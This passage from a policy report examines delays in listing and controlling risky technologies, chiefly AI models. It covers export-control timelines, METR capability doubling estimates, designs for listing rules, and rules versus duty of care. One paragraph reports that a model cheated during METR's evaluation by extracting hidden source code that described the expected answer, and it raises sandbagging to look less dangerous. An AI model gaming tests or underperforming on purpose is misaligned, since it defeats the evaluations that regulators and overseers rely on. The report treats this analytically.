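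The data show only that added procedure did not stop ordinary rulemaking. To measure how much it delays the most important rules, researchers would need the full time from first work to final text for a large number of those rules, and Pierce knew of no such study in 2012.

This debate matters less for export controls. American law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the ordinary comment procedure, and BIS did not have to follow it for intrusion software or rented chips, so the procedure explains little of the two longest BIS delays. It could matter much more if Congress gave the regulation of AI models to an agency that had to follow it.

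### Which delays were useful?

A delay can be worth its cost if officials use it to improve the control. It is reasonable to call an interval useful if it meets three conditions:

1. The wording improved, or the people who had to apply the control got ready for it.
2. The change dealt with a problem that somebody had documented.
3. Putting the control into force first and making the change later would have caused serious harm.

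The chip rule and the intrusion software rule differ on the third condition. BIS could fix the chip entry while it was in force, because an incomplete control still stopped some sales. If BIS had enforced its 2015 intrusion software proposal while revising it, the rule would have obstructed reports of security flaws.

| Interval | Length | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software: comments and renegotiation | 30½ months | Yes, though the members could have started sooner |
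| Intrusion software: revised text to US rule | 46½ months | Mostly not; BIS wrote a licence exception, but the international text was ready |
| Rented chips: request for comments to rule | 37 months | Unproven; there is no earlier public draft to compare with the rule |
| Model weights: adoption to compliance date | 4 months | Not for the wording; comments were due the day compliance began |
| Undressing tools: first warning to proposed ban | 81 months | No; the EU passed related laws but had no draft ban to improve |
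| High-risk uses in Annex III: postponement | 16 months | Only if the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027 |
| Mephedrone: time for national laws | 12 months | Partly; the EU later cut this period to six months |

Only one of the seven intervals clearly passes. The test is strict, and officials may have done useful work they never published. For rented chips, for example, the departments may have rejected several worse drafts. But an agency that wants credit for such work can publish a draft or explain what it changed.

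### Chosen cases and missing ones

These cases are not a random sample. Most are prominent AI controls, which may be unusually fast because of a scandal or unusually slow because of a dispute. They show what can take up time, but not how common each cause is.

A single case also rarely shows which cause mattered most. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) notes that White House review may be blamed for a delay caused by policy uncertainty or a dispute within the agency. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare many rules affected by different ones. Nobody outside government can tell how much of the 37 months for rented chips came from the departments' dispute and how much from doubts about legal authority. Even GAO, whose auditors had access to officials, could not establish why OSHA's scaffold standard took 19 years, because nobody had documented the reasons.

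The starting dates are also debatable. Only four of the ten rows in the first table have a dated risk assessment, and one of those assessments is British while the missing control is American. Changing the starting date can also change which stage took longest. If the count for AI cyberattack ability starts with the first British estimate in November 2025, the longest wait came before members of Congress introduced bills in July 2026. If it starts with the results published in May 2026, the longest wait is the time since the bills were introduced.

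The most serious gap is the risks that governments never listed. GAO's average of 93 months covers only standards that OSHA finished. It leaves out silica dust, beryllium and walking surfaces, which OSHA had been working on since 1997, 2000 and 2003. All three had already taken longer than the average when GAO reported in April 2012. The first table has the same weakness, since it includes only one risk without an adopted control, and even that one has bills before Congress.

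## Ways to build a list for fast-changing technology

Even a well-run agency needs some months to turn a risk assessment into a binding entry, and an AI ability can grow a good deal in that time. If the ability doubles every d months and listing takes T months, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(T/d).

BIS took about 11 months to go from the intelligence assessment to the entry on model weights. Over 11 months, an ability that doubles every four months grows 6.7-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows threefold. At the four-month doubling time, halving the delay to five and a half months would cut the growth from 6.7-fold to 2.6-fold.

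### How certain are the doubling times?

Both doubling times are close to estimates by METR, a research non-profit. AISI checked its own results against METR's. METR uses much the same method as AISI, but its tasks also cover general software work and machine learning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

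METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the work with a larger set of tasks, and the result depended heavily on which years it included:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth over 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 13.7-fold |

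METR published another update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would mean 8.3-fold growth over 11 months.

The choice of tasks accounts for part of this spread. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimated times for the others.

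Figures for single models are even less certain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. If horizons double every four months, that range spans more than eight months of progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, as 5 to 66 hours. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stands by the long-run trend but thinks many people overstate the precision of the individual figures. He calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because people usually work together on tasks that long, and METR's tasks involve no collaboration.

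Some critics doubt that the measure reflects much about real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. Extrapolation from benchmarks gives lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The slower growth matters more here because the calculation depends on the growth rate.

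METR's November update partly supports him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But cyberattacks probably resemble the benchmark's checkable tasks more than research does, because a break-in either works or fails.

The growth rate may also be rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would become 3.7 months.

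A drafter therefore can't rely on one growth figure. An entry that will take 11 months to complete has to remain usable whether the ability grows threefold or fourteenfold. Harm also depends on who uses the model and how well its targets are defended, so a model that can handle tasks six times as long won't necessarily cause six times the harm.

### Nine ways to save time

Some designs speed up the authority's decision. Others make a new decision unnecessary, because the entry already covers what comes next.

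| Design | Interval it shortens | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deadline | Assessment to adoption | Agency staff, and people who depend on work without a deadline |
| Temporary entry | Assessment to binding control | Lawful users, if the entry proves unnecessary |
| Power to update an annex | Proposal to adoption of a change | Legislators, who give up control of the details |
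| Threshold that moves by formula | Outdated threshold to new one | Developers, who must follow a moving limit |
| Tested capability | New model to coverage | Testers and developers |
| Company size or spending | New model to coverage | Large developers of harmless models |
| Class definition | New substitute to coverage | Makers of harmless relatives |
| Use-based control | New use of a product to coverage | Sellers who must check their customers |
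| Automatic review and removal | Discovery of a fault to its correction | The agency and everyone it consults |

A **legal deadline** works best if it covers every stage. The EU's drug rules set no fixed time limit for the Commission to adopt a listing, and that step took between 93 and 140 days. The law must also specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. It could require a public explanation, let affected people go to court, or put the proposed entry into force automatically. Automatic entry puts the most pressure on officials, but an overworked agency would then ban whatever it had failed to examine. It would be safer to require a decision by the deadline but allow the agency to decide against listing. Even then, officials may meet the deadline by taking staff away from risks that have none.

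The right length for a **temporary entry** depends on how fast the technology changes. American temporary drug listings last two years. An AI ability that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold in that time, so the evidence behind the entry would be outdated long before the entry expired. Over 90 days, the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, the ability would grow 1.7-fold. Short entries need frequent renewal, which can become a formality or not happen at all, as was probably the case with the satellite-image software. Lawmakers can reduce both risks by requiring the authority to publish its reasons for renewing an entry or letting it lapse.

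With a **power to update an annex**, the legislature writes a stable general definition and an agency keeps the numbers up to date. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends this structure because it lets officials make the details more precise without amending the law. For example, a statute could cover "AI models able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help", and an annex could name the tests and the pass mark. When models reached the top of the scale, as they did in AISI's tests, the agency would replace the test.

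Such flexibility has fairly wide support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can readily update, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends the same for any threshold that triggers an audit. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) is more cautious about writing detailed metrics into law at all. It argues that a common core of requirements, without too many specified numbers, may give companies more certainty in the long run. A company that has just built its compliance system around one test will not want a new test six months later. A notice period would help, but it would add to the delay. The power to make updates also fails if it excludes the change that officials need, such as lowering the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

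A **threshold that moves by formula** needs no further decisions once it is in force. Legislators could start at 10²⁶ training operations and multiply the figure by four each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the largest training runs. This keeps the number of covered models manageable but releases older models from control. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below the threshold after six months, even if it could still break into a hospital's network. To keep covering models with that ability, the threshold would probably have to fall, because better training methods achieve the same result with less computation. Drafters therefore have to choose whether the threshold should follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI with a 12-month threshold, and acknowledges problems with time-based thresholds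 and with relying on any single measure.

Drafters writing a **class definition** for AI have no equivalent of the chemical theory behind the fentanyl entry, but they can define a class by descent. An entry could cover a listed model, anything made by retraining it, and any model trained largely on its outputs. The FRONTIER Act would extend emergency orders in this way. A developer could then no longer avoid the listing by changing the model slightly and renaming it. But the class would also include harmless descendants, such as a version shrunk to correct spelling, unless the drafter exempted those that had lost the dangerous ability. It would not cover a rival's model that reached the same ability independently.

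A **use-based control** lists forbidden conduct, so it can apply to a new product on the day it appears. Governments seem to prefer this approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without a leading AI developer of their own, including the EU. It found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". These governments may have little choice, since they can regulate local users much more easily than a foreign laboratory.

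Controls on who may use a model can take effect earlier than controls on how it is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on a model's capability. It points out that existing thresholds mostly set requirements for developers and do little to determine who may obtain the capability afterwards. Under a tiered system, a hospital's security team might get a model that the public could not. However, someone has to check who the users are, and these checks can't restrict access once the model's weights are public.

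### One entry in three forms

Suppose legislators want developers to obtain a licence before they release a model that can break into defended computer networks without human help. They could write the entry in three ways:

- Compute threshold: a developer needs a licence for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations in total.
- Test result: a developer needs a licence for any model that breaks into a defended test network, without human help, in at least 3 of 10 official attempts.
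- Company size: a developer needs a licence for any AI model if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Suppose a start-up with $30 million in yearly revenue makes a model called Heron. It downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. That training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. The start-up then trains the model further on records of successful break-ins, which takes another 5 × 10²² operations. In official tests, Heron breaks into the network in 4 of 10 attempts.

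| Situation | Compute threshold | Test result | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron as first built | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue buys the start-up | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Testers get Heron without the tools its customers use, and it succeeds once in 10 attempts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The compute threshold misses Heron because its total training is only about 6% of the limit, and the start-up's own share is 0.05%. The size test also misses Heron at first, then covers it after the takeover, although the model has not changed. Both tests would cover a large company's translation model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, even if the model could not break into anything.

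Legislators often choose imperfect proxies anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that these proxies are easier to administer and explain, and that companies can predict whether the rule will apply to them. Revenue, for example, appears in audited accounts.

Only the test result identifies the danger the legislators had in mind, but chance strongly affects the result of such a short test. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 40%. If the attempts are independent, it has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than three times in 10 and falling outside the entry. A weaker model with a true success rate of 20% has a 32% chance of being covered. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 30, Heron's chance of falling outside the entry drops below 2%, and the weaker model's chance of being covered drops to about 1%. More attempts take more time and money. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks,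 even though a computer can score the tasks.

The required success rate matters just as much if the entry uses time horizons. In the model published by METR (2026), the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours. An entry with a four-hour limit would cover this model at a 50% success rate and exclude it at 80%.

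A model's behaviour can also distort test results. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Such cheating makes a model look better at the task than it is, whereas deliberately performing badly (sandbagging) would make it look less dangerous. If a licence depends on the result, the developer also has a reason not to try very hard to get the model's best performance.

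The law should not let developers judge their own systems. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that it did not adequately support its findings, partly because of problems with a staff survey. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra read new evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold its own policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A company and an outside reader can easily disagree about what counts as "dramatic". A count of successful break-ins is harder to dispute if an independent body runs the test.

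Legislators can combine the three forms. They could use compute or company size to decide which developers must submit models for testing, and use the test results to decide which models need a licence. Heron would still avoid routine testing, so the authority would also need the power to test any model it had reason to suspect, for example because of a customer's report or an advertisement promising automatic break-ins. This combination is similar to the EU's approach to general-purpose models.

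### Review and removal

An entry that no longer serves a purpose still costs money, and officials rarely get credit for removing one. With **automatic review and removal**, the drafter decides in advance when an entry must be reviewed or will lapse. The entry that covers Heron might lapse after 12 months unless the authority published new test results to justify it. It might also require an immediate review if someone published the weights of an equally capable model, because a licence requirement would then have much less effect.

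*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation, with periodic reviews and updates, as the default for new technologies. For possible extreme harms, it also recommends planning for scenarios that have not yet occurred, since a review of past experience would miss them. The law also has to require a decision at the end of each review. The AI Act requires no such decision after the Commission's yearly assessments.

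If an unnecessary entry would do more damage than a gap in control, it should expire automatically unless officials renew it. If a gap of a few weeks could let someone publish dangerous weights, the entry should continue until officials remove it. Either way, the authority needs to explain its changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some AI companies had weakened their safety commitments without clear justification. Without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company's commitments, or a public list, had been sensibly updated or weakened.

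### Lists or a general duty of care

Legislators could also do without a list and require developers to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm. The law professor Louis Kaplow gave the classic economic analysis of this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, a rule, such as a speed limit, settles what is allowed before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves much of that decision to a court or official afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone applies it or gets advice about it. Rules therefore tend to suit conduct that occurs often and in similar forms, while standards tend to suit rare and varied cases.

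As an invented example for AI, suppose a detailed rule costs $20 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while a general duty of care costs $2 million to write and $1 million to apply to each model. The rule saves $900,000 per model, so it recovers its extra $18 million after 20 models. If developers release 36 relevant models a year, the rule has to stay usable for about seven months to break even. If they release four, it has to last five years. Rapid change shortens the life of a rule and so favours a duty of care. Rules suit chip exports better than AI models, because exporters can apply one performance threshold to a very large number of sales.

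*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that rules written for particular technologies can make the law less adaptable and less coherent, and that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation. The American entry on satellite-image software supports the point about adaptability, because its drafters tied it to one type of neural network.

But a general duty also involves delay, because developers learn exactly what it requires only when a court or regulator decides a case. In an ordinary negligence case, that happens after somebody has been harmed. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, but warn that harm from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little opportunity to learn that way.

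Their study also shows that a vague commitment may require little of a company. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often promised to act "as appropriate", or described the risk they would not accept with words such as "severe" without defining a measure. The scores rate companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practice. But a law that makes companies follow such documents can be hard to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation of California's law.

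Risk-based rules have weaknesses that better drafting won't remove. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski argues that risk regulation deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify and can make policy choices look like technical ones. For instance, whether 3 successful break-ins in 10 are too many depends partly on how much danger the public should accept, which no test can determine. She adds that risk regulation usually tries to make a technology safe enough to use, without seriously considering whether people would be better off not using it. It also typically doesn't compensate people who are injured, whereas liability law can.

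A list and a duty of care can work together. The EU's ban on undressing tools specifies the forbidden output, so authorities have a clear target. It also requires reasonable safeguards, so the expected precautions can improve with the technology. For dangerous capabilities, a list could specify which known abilities developers must test for, and a duty of care could cover unforeseen models.

### When is it worth waiting?

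Waiting has value if better information will arrive in time to change the decision. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and better tests will settle the question in three months. If the government restricts the model now and it turns out to be harmless, users lose 10 units of benefit over those months, so the expected loss from acting now is 0.8 × 10, or 8. If the government waits and the model is dangerous, it does H units of damage, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × H. The two are equal when H is 40, so the government should wait if the damage would be smaller than that and act now if it would be larger.

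Whether it is better to act or wait may depend on how much of the damage people can undo. If the damage is 100 units but a later control could repair 70 of them, the expected loss from waiting is 6, less than the loss from acting. If nobody can repair any of it, the expected loss from waiting is 20. The theft or publication of a dangerous model's weights is close to this second case.

Nobody knows these figures for a real model, and Kaminski's warning about policy choices that look technical applies to this calculation too. The calculation can still expose weak arguments. A government that wants to wait should be able to say what information it expects and when. BIS could have done so while the intrusion software entry was being fixed, but it could hardly have done so for most of the wait that followed.

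Acting at once is also risky because mistaken controls can do lasting damage. A start-up that closes during a three-month ban will not reopen when the ban ends. If *Law Proofing the Future* is right about early designs, companies may also build their products around a poor definition and later resist efforts to correct it.

The best choice is often a control that allows a government to decide later whether to permit or restrict a release. For a new open-weight model, a government could require the developer to keep the weights private for 60 days while independent testers examine it, but let customers use the model online during that time. If the model proved harmless, the developer and its users would have waited two months for the weights to be released. If it proved dangerous, the developer could still restrict access, and nobody outside the company would have a copy unless someone had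 stolen the weights.
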